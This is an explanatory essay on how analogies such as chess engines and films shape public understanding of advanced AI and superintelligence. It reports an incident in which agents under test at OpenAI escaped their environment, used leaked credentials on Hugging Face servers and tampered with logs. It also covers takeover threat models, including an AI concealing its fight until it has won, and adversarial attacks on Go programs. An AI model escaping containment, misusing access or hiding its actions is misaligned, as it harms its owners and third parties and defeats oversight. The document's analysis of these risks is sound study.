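# Explaining the capabilities of advanced AI to the public through games and fiction

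## Why advanced AI is explained by comparison

Artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to software that does work people associate with thinking, such as translating text, recognising faces, playing chess or writing programs. Most of the people who vote on AI, report on it or legislate for it have no technical training in the field, and they mostly encounter advanced AI through comparisons. A speaker might liken the system to a chess engine that always wins, a clever assistant or the murderous computer in a film. The habit predates the technology. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) traces the idea of thinking machines back through Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot". Bender argues that scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines draw on what their audiences already know from science fiction. The accuracy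 of such comparisons is a separate question from their effect on people's beliefs.

### What there is to explain

Capability means what a system can do, not what it aims to do or what its owners permit. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, prefer the term "agentic tool", which allows for some autonomy without assuming human-like intentions.

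In December 2026, the strongest AI systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and break into computer networks without human help. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes a break-in that became public during the year. Agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of their test environment, used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with the logs. AI systems are much less capable of acting directly on physical things, since they cannot lift or assemble anything unless a machine or a person does it for them.

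A superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, would go well beyond this. The term has recently become harder to use. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would now call AI "super intelligence", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). Nwafor (2026) reported in *UNGA* that he objected to "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound fake. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that the term already describes hypothetical machines. Under the official usage, it covers both those machines and today's chatbots.

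### How an analogy works

An analogy is a comparison that carries relations over from something familiar, the source, to something unfamiliar, the target. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives an example in which a bathtub is the source and the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is the target. Water from the tap corresponds to emissions, water going down the drain to the removal of the gas, and the water level to the amount of gas in the air. The analogy works even though water and carbon dioxide have little in common, because in both cases the stock changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, and this relation is what carries over.

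According to Gentner and Smith, a listener first matches each part of one case to a single part of the other. If carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is compared to water in a bathtub, the drain cannot stand for both emissions and removal. The listener then uses facts about the source that are connected to the matched relations to infer corresponding facts about the target. Someone who knows that a tub empties only when water drains faster than the tap adds it will correctly conclude that carbon dioxide will fall only when removal exceeds emissions. Finally, the listener checks whether the conclusion is true of the target and whether it helps with the problem at hand.

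This process leaves out many details, most of them harmlessly. Bubble bath, for example, plays no part in the matched relations, so nobody draws conclusions about the atmosphere from it. Leaving out the speed of the system is more serious. A tub responds quickly to the tap, but carbon dioxide levels take several decades to respond to a change in emissions, so a listener who thinks only of the tub may decide that there is plenty of time to act. Gentner and Smith mention speed as a difference that the comparison can bring to people's attention. That will happen for someone who knows a little about both systems, but not for someone who has learned about the atmosphere only from the bathtub.

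Lay audiences for AI are usually in this position. Gentner (2025) stresses in *Analogy* that conclusions drawn by analogy are not guaranteed to be true, and the safeguard is to test them against existing knowledge of the thing being explained. Nobody can run that test straight away on a prediction, and nearly every claim about superintelligence is a prediction.

People also tend to choose analogies by surface likeness. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment in which Trench and Minervino asked participants to argue persuasively by analogy in situations that paralleled the plots of popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of participants used the film when the situation also looked like the film, compared with 30% when only the plot matched. This suggests that a talking computer will remind people of a film about a talking computer more readily than of a badly run bureaucracy,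 even where the bureaucracy is the closer match for how things might go wrong.

The choice of comparison can decide an argument's conclusion in advance. When an American judge ordered Microsoft in 2002 to include a rival's software with Windows, one critic online asked whether every six-pack of Coke should contain a can of Pepsi. A defender of the ruling answered that if Ford had a monopoly on cars, nobody would let it sell them with only Ford radios and tyres. Gentner and Smith quote both analogies. Each is internally consistent, and the disagreement is about whether the comparison should include Microsoft's monopoly.

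### Success, method and the size of the gap

A listener can learn from a comparison that a capable system will succeed, how it will succeed, or how far its ability exceeds the listener's own. In ordinary life, people can know one of these without the others. A patient who chooses a good surgeon expects the operation to work but usually could not describe any of its steps. A burglar's confession may describe the whole method and show no great skill. A league table shows the gap between two teams but not how either of them plays.

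In the chess comparison, a spectator can be sure that the engine will win without foreseeing its moves. Films mostly show a particular method, such as an army of robots. Audiences can confuse the claim that a superior system would win with a claim about how it would win. Someone who finds the robot army absurd may reject the first claim, although the army was only one illustration of how a system might win. People who are confident that a system would win "somehow" can just as easily overlook that nobody has named a workable method or asked what would stand in its way.

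### Why plain description falls short

Several critics want to give up comparisons and describe AI literally. Sinha argues that the current vocabulary distorts understanding and derails law and policy. A chief example is "hallucination", the industry's word for a false statement by a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, so the word suggests a mind that normally sees the truth and has briefly lost it. Sinha says the program performs the same operation whether its output is true or false. Freire and colleagues suggest replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with the statement that its output contains the answer. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of the field on the Making Science Public blog, summarises a 2026 paper in which Inie, Zukerman and Bender go further, proposing "probabilistic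 automation" for AI and "conversation simulator" for chatbot.

Wordings like these are more accurate because they don't suggest a mind, but they convey little about capability. A description of the mechanism fits weak and strong systems equally well. "Text-prediction engine" describes both a program that cannot hold a conversation and the agents that entered Hugging Face's servers. The substitutes are usually metaphorical too. Freire and colleagues record proposals to replace "hallucination" with "mirage", "confabulation" or "bullshit", and concede that each has metaphorical commitments of its own. Even "intelligence" is imprecise. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, called it a suitcase word because people pack reasoning, perception, learning, planning and self-awareness into it.

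Superintelligence poses a further problem because no living example exists. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong raised this in a post titled *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* The contributor could find no equivalent of Einstein, who serves as an example of human genius, and blamed this for the public's indifference to the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. The contributor asked for an explanation that would arouse as much fear as standing in a lion's enclosure, without a thick book or a detour through science fiction.

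The contributor had already heard the standard comparisons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI, had compared facing a superintelligence to facing a financial market or the chess program Stockfish. In each case, people defer because they cannot hope to outguess the other side. The contributor agreed that both examples convey powerlessness but found them too narrow. Extending superiority at chess to every kind of action seemed "laughably unrealistic", and listeners often laugh at the idea. People can also easily see markets and chess engines as mostly harmless tools, like calculators. Stories about a tyrant with drones and mass surveillance were frightening enough, but they keep a human in command. The contributor suspected that these stories also feed an arms race, because they imply that the good side must get the technology first.

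The post's own attempt at a concrete example is about aircraft. NASA's X-43 flew at 3.27 kilometres per second and light travels through air at about 299,700, so a greater intelligence would have plenty of room to build something faster. But that ratio, roughly 90,000 to one, only measures how far the aircraft was from a physical limit, not how much closer any engineer, human or artificial, could get.

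One reader replied with comparisons to whole agents instead of single skills. The contributor accepted these as the best available, though they convey quite different things.

- **An adult and a toddler.** The adult somehow knows the child's secrets and steers the child in ways the child notices afterwards, if at all. This conveys success and something of the method, which is manipulation. It omits that most adults wish the child well and that the child grows up.
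- **Humans and gorillas.** Gorillas have watched another species take over the Earth without any means of grasping how. The outcome is vivid and the method stays blank. Humans, though, had hands, large numbers and many thousands of years, none of which a new piece of software has to begin with.
- **An intelligence agency.** A superintelligence stands to Mossad, the Israeli secret service, as Mossad stands to an ordinary person. The reader then imagined a million such agencies, able to slow down time and working only online. This one is about the size of the gap, but it offers a ratio with no unit, and it builds in hostile intent from the start.

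Another reply was that the concept may not have been missing. Films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had made rogue machines familiar decades earlier. On this view, people discount the danger because it seems distant and because history has many examples of enemies with new weapons but none of a species smarter than humans.

A single post cannot show how common the complaint is, and this one's author wants people to be afraid as much as to understand. The post compares the task to adding a smell to household gas so that people notice a danger they would otherwise miss. A gas company knows there is gas in the pipe, but people disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. A comparison that reliably frightens people may be no better as an explanation than one that does not.

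### The comparisons in use

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, a 2023 catalogue by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 comparisons, but a few types account for most of what a lay audience hears. Comparing AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, suggests that it has uses but no aims, so responsibility stays with the person using it. Comparing it to a mind or a brain suggests understanding. Animals suggest training and instinct, though critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" mean that the models mimic language, stringing words together by probability without grasping their meaning. Aliens suggest an intelligence with nothing human behind it, and the usual emblem is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction. Game opponents suggest superiority within fixed rules, while film villains such as HAL 9000 and Skynet suggest a motive and a plot.

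Making Science Public arranges many of these comparisons by how human they make AI seem, from maps and calculators at the bottom, through parrots and interns, to genies and the Terminator at the top. This order does not reflect capability, since a chess engine belongs near the bottom even though it beats every human player.

The best measurements of how ordinary people describe AI are in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked roughly a thousand Americans a month to complete the phrase "AI is like", in twelve of the months from May 2023 to August 2024, and sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into twenty groups. Tools and brains each took 10%, search engines 9%, and robots, which included references to the Terminator, 8%. Animals took 2% and gods 1%. The researchers also used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit in place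 of "AI" better than "it". By this measure, human-like comparisons became 34% more frequent over the period. The warmth of the comparisons rose by 41%, while the competence they implied fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and those to computers and search engines less so. The question was about how AI works, so the answers concern the chatbots of the time and are a poor guide to how people imagine a superintelligence.

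The evidence is weaker for the period after August 2024. *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, a post on the blog Making Science Public, compares a list of AI metaphors from 2024 with one from 2025. Much of the 2024 list consists of crystal balls, oracles, wizards and digital assistants. The 2025 list includes funhouse mirrors, snake oil and theft, with a few more hopeful images, such as "aeroplanes for the mind", added around the start of 2026. The blogger, who compiled both lists with the help of the chatbot Claude, sees a move from hype to criticism. But the 2024 list came from public talk and marketing and the 2025 list mainly from academic papers, so some of the change may be due to the different sources.

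The people who build AI have no agreed description of it to give the public. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023, and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. One of the main debates it found was over whether an AI system is a passive tool or a humanlike "digital mind".

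Agents have sharpened that debate. In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the Hugging Face incident as the rise and fall of three secret "AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the account "dangerously misleading" because its human language would lead readers to attribute too much of a human society to the agents. In the same message, Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers needed far better testing and containment.

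## What the chess comparison claims and where it may fail

A beginner playing Stockfish, a free chess program stronger than any human, cannot predict its next move but can be almost certain of losing. Yudkowsky has long used this contrast to explain superintelligence. He and Nate Soares summarize it in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that as AIs get smarter, their exact actions become harder to predict, but their success in reaching whatever they are steering towards becomes easier to predict.

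### The argument from predictable victory

In an older essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess the next move, he would pick whatever looked best to him, regardless of which man was playing. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is therefore a belief about how the game will end. He assigns most of the probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss would count against his belief.

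The essay's other example is a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict the destination. This prediction depends on knowing that the driver wants to get to the airport, knows the roads and plans well enough to get there.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and AI safety, explains why we can't predict the stronger player's moves. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers gave up the ability to predict its moves when they built a stronger player than themselves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

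The blogger titotal reports in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought it pointless to go into the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A player far stronger than its opponent nearly always gets the result it is playing for.
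2. The weaker side cannot foresee the stronger side's moves, because that would take equal strength.
3. So when the weaker side cannot see how it would lose, that is no evidence that it will win.
4. A superintelligence would stand to humanity, in the world at large, as Stockfish stands to an amateur at chess.
5. It would be playing for a result that humans do not want.
6. Humans should therefore expect to lose, even if nobody can describe how.

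The first three steps describe chess and few people dispute them, but the third is easy to overrate. A spectator who cannot see how Stockfish will win would see just as little if it had no way to win, so failing to see it is not evidence either way. Confidence that Stockfish will win comes from the record of past games. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, would stake life savings on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human games, winning a hundred games against all the world's grandmasters, conferring over one move a day, before they won one. Nobody has held that match, but years of results make the bet reasonable. There are no results for a superintelligence against humanity, so confidence about that contest has to rest on the fourth step.

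### Two kinds of efficiency

In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe more exactly how large the gap must be. They observe that when Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player on record, makes a move that looks bad, a sensible amateur looks at the board again to find out what the move does instead of celebrating. They call this attitude a kind of respect, and complain that Hollywood's clever characters never earn it.

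Yudkowsky and Soares take the idea from finance. Suppose an uncle buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he enjoyed *Super Mario Bros.* and expects the company to prosper. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If they had not, the first fund to learn about the game would have bought shares and raised the price before the uncle could buy. The price may still turn out to be wrong, but the uncle cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. Economists call such a market efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares think "inexploitable" would have caused fewer misunderstandings, since the claim is only that most people cannot profit from the errors. There are exceptions, and they mention friends who made money by predicting how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices.

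Epistemic efficiency extends this from prices to any kind of estimate. Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob in some domain if Bob cannot predict how her estimates are wrong. Aliens with far more advanced science than ours would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But it would be foolish to expect them to guess 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light and easy to overlook. The aliens can make that correction themselves if a human can think of it.

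Instrumental efficiency is the same relation applied to action. Alice is instrumentally efficient relative to Bob if Bob cannot predict any of the ways in which she falls short of her goals. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, the test is whether Bob can think of a strategy that would serve her goals better than the one she chose. Carlsen is efficient relative to nearly everyone, but not relative to Stockfish. A club player who is only moderately better than an opponent is not efficient relative to that opponent, because the stronger player usually wins but sometimes makes blunders that the loser correctly recognises.

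Both kinds of efficiency are relative to an observer and a domain, and the examples are narrower than the concept. A stock market is efficient only in its estimates. Nobody can pay a market for a nuclear plant design that no engineer could improve. Companies are not instrumentally efficient either, according to Arbital, since a share price often jumps when a firm fires a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years. Even chess programs, according to the article, were efficient only relative to ordinary players, and a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move. An agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain is still hypothetical.

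A commenter on the article doubted that efficiency matters much to arguments about danger, because most of them concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and nothing special happens when a system becomes smarter in every way. Someone replied that efficiency is a compact answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will fail through an error they can already see. That answer works only if the AI is that capable, and the person who gave it conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

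### What the Elo formula adds

Chess also allows the gap to be measured. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on results, and the difference between two ratings yields an expected score, with a win worth 1 point and a draw worth ½. For player A, with rating Ra, against player B, with rating Rb, the formula is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player's expected score against an equally rated opponent is 0.5. A player rated 400 points lower than the opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or odds of ten to one against, and every further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten.

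titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100 and that of Stockfish 14, the version they played, at 3549. The difference is 2,449, which divided by 400 is 6.12, and 10 to the power 6.12 is about 1.3 million. The blogger can therefore expect to score one point in roughly 1.3 million games. Against Carlsen, at 2853, the same sum gives one in 24,000.

Nobody has tested such a figure directly. Ratings are based mostly on games between players of similar strength, and the formula assumes that the same pattern holds across large gaps. An error of 100 points in either rating would change the answer by a factor of 1.8. titotal suspects that the true chance of beating Stockfish is even lower, perhaps about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. The blogger adds that the chance of beating Carlsen would depend more on whether he was drunk.

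The formula also assumes that a single number can measure a player's strength. Mr. Humman, a complacent club player in Yudkowsky's 2025 story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, argues that no number can rank players, because some are good at one tactic and some at another. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, a title the story equates with a rating of at least 2400. A young woman at the grocery points out that he would need a rating of 2330 to have that chance, which matches the formula.

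Mr. Humman is partly right. One of the story's readers cited 2020 research by Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, which suggests that real games are shaped like spinning tops. The height represents skill, and stronger strategies beat weaker ones. The width represents the room for strategies of similar skill to beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and it narrows at the highest skill levels. Style can therefore decide a game between near-equals, but it hardly matters when the gap is hundreds of Elo points. No comparable measurement exists for general ability in the world, because an Elo rating needs a large pool of players who have actually played each other.

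### Rules, information and starting forces

Chess differs from the real world in that players choose from a short list of legal moves, see the whole board, and begin with identical pieces.

titotal thinks that the first two differences favour the AI. Secret information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology and the possibility of betrayal all give the more intelligent side more to work with. Yudkowsky takes the same view, and has compared the problem to sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. The people who built it would be surprised by the cold air, because they would not know the law relating temperature and pressure. A player who does not know all the rules can lose by a move that they would not have recognised as legal.

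But the fixed rules of chess also help explain why engines are so good at it, as the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. AlphaZero, they explain, learned by trial and error and could return to the same position as often as necessary to see where different moves led. Nobody can rerun an election or a war. Software is a partial exception, since a program can attack a copy of a computer network thousands of times before attacking the real one. An AI's advantage in the world might therefore be large where it can rehearse easily and much smaller where every attempt is public and final.

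A more serious weakness of the comparison is that chess gives both sides equal armies. An amateur can beat Stockfish if the engine starts without its queen, as titotal did repeatedly. In a conflict with a newly discovered rogue AI, humanity would start with control of nearly everything, including the power stations and the buildings that house the AI's servers. titotal also argues that an AI would find it somewhat hard to outthink a missile.

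One of the blog's readers answered that everything here depends on discovering the AI early. The reader argued that spotting deception is itself a contest of wits, and that a superintelligence would not reveal the fight until it had won. This may be right, but it replaces the chess comparison with a different game, in which one side has to gather strength unnoticed on machines that the other side owns and can inspect. Chess has no hidden pieces, so Stockfish's results don't help predict who would win that game. The Hugging Face break-in is mixed evidence, since the agents tampered with the logs but people discovered the intrusion anyway.

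### Games in which extra skill stops helping

Greater intelligence helps a player win only when there is still room to play better. In tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses), a careful child can draw against any computer, even a superintelligent one, because the game has so few positions that a player can soon learn to play it perfectly.

Chess itself may have a ceiling, a level of strength beyond which an even stronger engine would not beat a very good one. Top grandmasters often draw against each other, and top engines do so even more often, so perfect play by both sides may well lead to a draw. An amateur plays far below that ceiling and loses by making mistakes. The comparison therefore depends on how far humans are from the ceiling in the things that matter outside chess.

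People who find the comparison persuasive usually reply that the world has vastly more possible states and actions than chess, and that humans visibly handle it badly. They infer that there is plenty of room to outperform us. Poor human performance supports this inference better than the number of possibilities does, because that number does not determine how strongly skill affects results. A national lottery also has millions of possible outcomes, but skill is useless in it.

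Barak and Edelman argue that skill affects results less the further ahead a plan reaches. They compare this to weather forecasting. A sophisticated computer simulation easily beats a rule of thumb over a few days, but its advantage shrinks over longer periods, and past some point no amount of computing beats the seasonal average. They expect business and politics to behave the same way, because small events have large effects and many unpredictable people are involved. If so, an AI would make a superb engineer but would have no great advantage as a chief executive or head of state.

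As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Those who became doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on raw information processing, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

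These figures are weak support for a claim about superintelligence. Medical schools select by examination and voters do not, so the scores partly reflect how people enter each profession. The data also cover only the human range, and greater ability could bring modest gains within that range but large ones far beyond it. Barak and Edelman describe their claims as more likely true than false rather than proven. One reader objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a decisive advantage, while the essay would have to rule out all of them. Another pointed out that scientists also make long-range plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

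The weather argument itself is harder to dismiss. It applies to AI plans that depend on predicting a long chain of human reactions, but it matters less for plans that the AI can adjust as people react. A driver can reach the airport without forecasting the traffic an hour ahead, because there is time to respond to each jam as it comes.

### One skill and a known goal

Stockfish only plays chess. It cannot act outside the game, for example by bribing the referee or switching off its opponent's clock, so people who have no chance of beating it still have no reason to fear it elsewhere. Barak and Edelman note that a ten-dollar calculator outperforms every human at arithmetic without alarming anyone. The LessWrong contributor who asked for a more concrete picture of superintelligence had the same difficulty with the chess example.

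This objection was stronger when the best AI systems were specialists. A single system can now prove theorems, write software and break into networks. Its abilities are still uneven, and separate skills don't amount to the all-round mastery that the fourth step of the argument requires. But machine superiority is no longer confined to one narrow field at a time.

The engine's goal raises a different problem. In his early essay, Yudkowsky states that we can predict Kasparov's victory because we know his goal. The rules of chess supply that goal and make it the exact opposite of the other player's. No such rules fix a superintelligence's goal or set it against ours. If the argument works, it shows that a superintelligence would get what it was aiming for. Nothing about chess supports the fifth step, that this would be bad for people. Yudkowsky and Soares defend that step on other grounds, but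 a listener who hears only the comparison assumes hostility without hearing an argument for it, because chess players are opponents by definition.

### Humans with engines of their own

Asking a computer for help is cheating in ordinary chess, but people in a conflict with an AI would use every tool they had, including other AIs. Barak and Edelman therefore suggest imagining a contest between two companies rather than the usual one between humans and machines. One company would be run entirely by AI, and the other would have a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

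Their case depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal is a piece of work that people can judge on its merits when it is finished, such as a bridge design, a program that passes its tests or a won game of chess. A long-term goal, such as increasing a country's wealth over a generation, requires a strategy whose value becomes clear only after years. They argue that AIs with short-term goals can supply most of the technology's power without planning to take over. In their view, humans would lose control only if an AI with long-term goals far outclassed people using AIs with short-term goals.

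Those people would have some advantages. Checking a solution is generally easier than finding it, so a weaker party can often verify a stronger party's work. Short-term AIs could also help programmers produce much more formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification. This would close off many ways of breaking in.

Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that chess history seems at first to contradict them. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer contributes anything. Yudkowsky mocks the hope for such partnerships in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, where Mr. Humman, who has just lost, offers to team up with the visiting master so that each can cover the other's weaknesses.

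The history shows that a human adds nothing to a top engine's play, but not that a human using a top engine would lose. An amateur who copies Stockfish's moves from a phone will hold their own against another copy of Stockfish, so the odds of one in 1.3 million no longer apply. People's chances against an advanced AI would then depend on whether their own tools are close to it in strength, whether they can act on the tools' advice quickly enough, and whether the tools keep working for them. A chess engine meets the last condition because it plays the best move for whoever is using it. That is less safe to assume of the agents that escaped their test environment at OpenAI, which were also tools under test.

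Barak and Edelman wrote when AI systems could carry out only short tasks. Today's agents finish much longer ones, though nothing on the scale of a strategy lasting years. The boundary between short-term and long-term work has moved, and the essay gives no reason to expect it to stop at any particular point.

### Blind spots in Stockfish and in Go programs

The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a case in which the argument survives even though a superhuman player has a weakness that ordinary people can see. In the position shown, White has extra pieces but no way through Black's defences, which chess players call a fortress. Black can keep moving the king back and forth indefinitely, so a beginner can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish scores it as winning for White until its search gets near enough to the fifty-move rule, which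 allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

The engine has this weakness because it examines an enormous number of continuations and does comparatively little to assess the position as a whole, so its search doesn't reach a fact that emerges only after a hundred quiet moves. The post's author once saw something similar in a puzzle that the author and a friend had judged a draw. The engine's evaluation at first differed from theirs, but it soon changed to a draw once they stepped through the engine's own suggested moves one by one. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies more heavily on a neural network, does no better on these positions.

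According to one commenter, Stockfish's developers could probably fix the problem. They accept a change only after testing it in games between versions of the program, and code for detecting fortresses has not strengthened the program enough to justify the added complexity. The blind spot remains because it almost never makes Stockfish lose a game. The author concludes that an AI could likewise fail at puzzles that people find easy and still win a struggle for control of the future.

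This works as a reply to people who feel safe because an AI makes silly mistakes. It also means that Stockfish is not strictly instrumentally efficient, even relative to beginners, since a beginner can sometimes see that it has misjudged a position. The stronger side can therefore win predictably without being efficient, and can even make visible mistakes, provided that the weaker side cannot cause them when it matters.

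In the board game Go, people have found a way to beat a superhuman program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. The attack lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around an enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2023.

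Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of the trap, repeatedly attacking and retraining it, and changing the design of its neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new variations on the same ring.

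The Go results are the best counterexample to the claim that a far stronger player cannot lose to an ordinary person. They show that the first step of the argument does not always hold, and that a player can be superhuman on average but have a disastrous worst case. They may offer limited comfort, though, because people had played against superhuman Go programs for years without noticing the ring. A computer found it by playing a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. Developers can test an AI system in a laboratory the same way, which is a good reason to search for weaknesses before release. They would be unlikely to get thousands of practice games against an AI already acting in the world against its owners' wishes.

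### The same argument as a story

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* turns most of this dispute into a comedy. Mr. Humman believes that he belongs to the "top tier" of chess, beyond which nothing important is left to learn. Mr. Assi, a visiting International Master, beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay, and Mr. Humman attributes his loss to luck. He can admit that Mr. Assi is faster, because speed is visible, but he cannot imagine that Mr. Assi's moves are better.

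Tessa, the young woman from the grocery, then argues with him at length. Halfway through, the subject changes from chess to AI, and Mr. Humman applies his reasoning about himself to humanity. He argues that humans are in the top tier of intelligence because they have language and abstract thought, so any machine will always find it worthwhile to employ them. Mosquito-sized robots land on both their necks, and they fall dead.

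As an argument, the story adds little to the numbered steps. It targets the belief that intelligence has a low ceiling, a version of the tic-tac-toe objection that is more flattering to humans. Tessa's best answer is that the same reasoning would prove that a human is no smarter than a squirrel. This refutes the claim that nothing can be smarter than a person, but it doesn't settle how much a given advantage in intelligence would help, which is what titotal and Barak and Edelman dispute.

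Many commenters disliked the story, including several who shared Yudkowsky's views. They found it condescending and, at an estimated 42 minutes, too long. Some said that readers who held any of Mr. Humman's opinions would take offence and leave before reaching the answers, so the story could persuade only people who already agreed. One thought Mr. Humman was a straw man whose errors nobody influential in AI makes. Another regretted that Yudkowsky drops the analogy halfway through and never uses the character he has so carefully built.

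One reader also complained about errors in the story's chess. Mr. Humman is surprised that his opponent castled so early, although early castling is standard advice for beginners, and the "Ethiopian" opening he prides himself on does not exist. The reader thought these errors mattered because a story about people who misjudge expertise should get the chess right.

Others defended the story. One found it helpful and would not have shortened it. Another recognised Mr. Humman in a colleague who builds AI software and whose first answer to the danger was "I'd just pull the plug". The most practical comment came from someone who had given a seven-minute talk about AI risk at a public-speaking club. The speaker relied on reports of AI systems already misbehaving, and used the chess comparison only to remind people how it feels to be helpless against a better player. The audience was sceptical at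 first but, in the speaker's judgement, not by the end. These commenters chose to post on one forum, so their remarks cannot show how the story affects a lay audience, but the chess comparison can support the speaker's modest use of it.

### What chess conveys

Chess conveys success better than it conveys method or the size of the gap. Anyone who has lost badly to a stronger player knows how it feels to be sure of the result but unable to explain it in advance. Chess also conveys the size of the gap, even with a number, but that number, one in 1.3 million, describes a contest with equal armies and no outside help. It has no equivalent in politics, war or business.

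Chess conveys nothing about method, and people who use the comparison treat this as a strength because they hold that a superior player's moves can't be foreseen. This is true of the exact moves, but Barak and Edelman note that experts can often work out an engine's intermediate aims once a game is over. Even a beginner knows beforehand that a bishop will move diagonally and that Stockfish will not win by illegally adding a second queen. Similarly, a passenger who cannot predict a single turn on the way to the airport still knows that the car will keep to the roads, and can look at a map to see where they go.

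## Chess with missing pieces as a test of skill against resources

Chess players have long evened out unequal matches by having the stronger side start with pieces missing. The results of these "odds games" give some idea of how much extra material it takes to make up for a lack of skill. In 2023 titotal tried this against Stockfish and concluded that enough material beats any amount of skill. Within two years, results from engines built specially for odds games had overturned most of the numbers behind that conclusion.

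### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side using the board editor on Lichess, a free chess website, and set the engine to its highest level, with one second of calculation per move. With Stockfish's queen missing, titotal won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering their own queen. With both of its bishops missing, titotal lost, won, lost and won again. A missing rook was much harder to exploit. titotal lost about 20 games before managing a draw, and needed some 30 more to get a single win. With only a knight missing, Stockfish won every time.

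titotal's method was to avoid risks and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full army comes to 39 points, leaving out the king. Without its queen Stockfish had 30, which gave titotal 30% more. Once both sides have exchanged all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18 and the advantage has grown to 50%. The engine also has fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

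titotal took this as an answer to the argument from predictable victory. At some level of disadvantage a task becomes too hard for any intelligence, and the blogger thought a rogue AI might face a disadvantage of that size. It would also follow that people working with a weaker AI that they could control might defeat a much smarter one that they could not.

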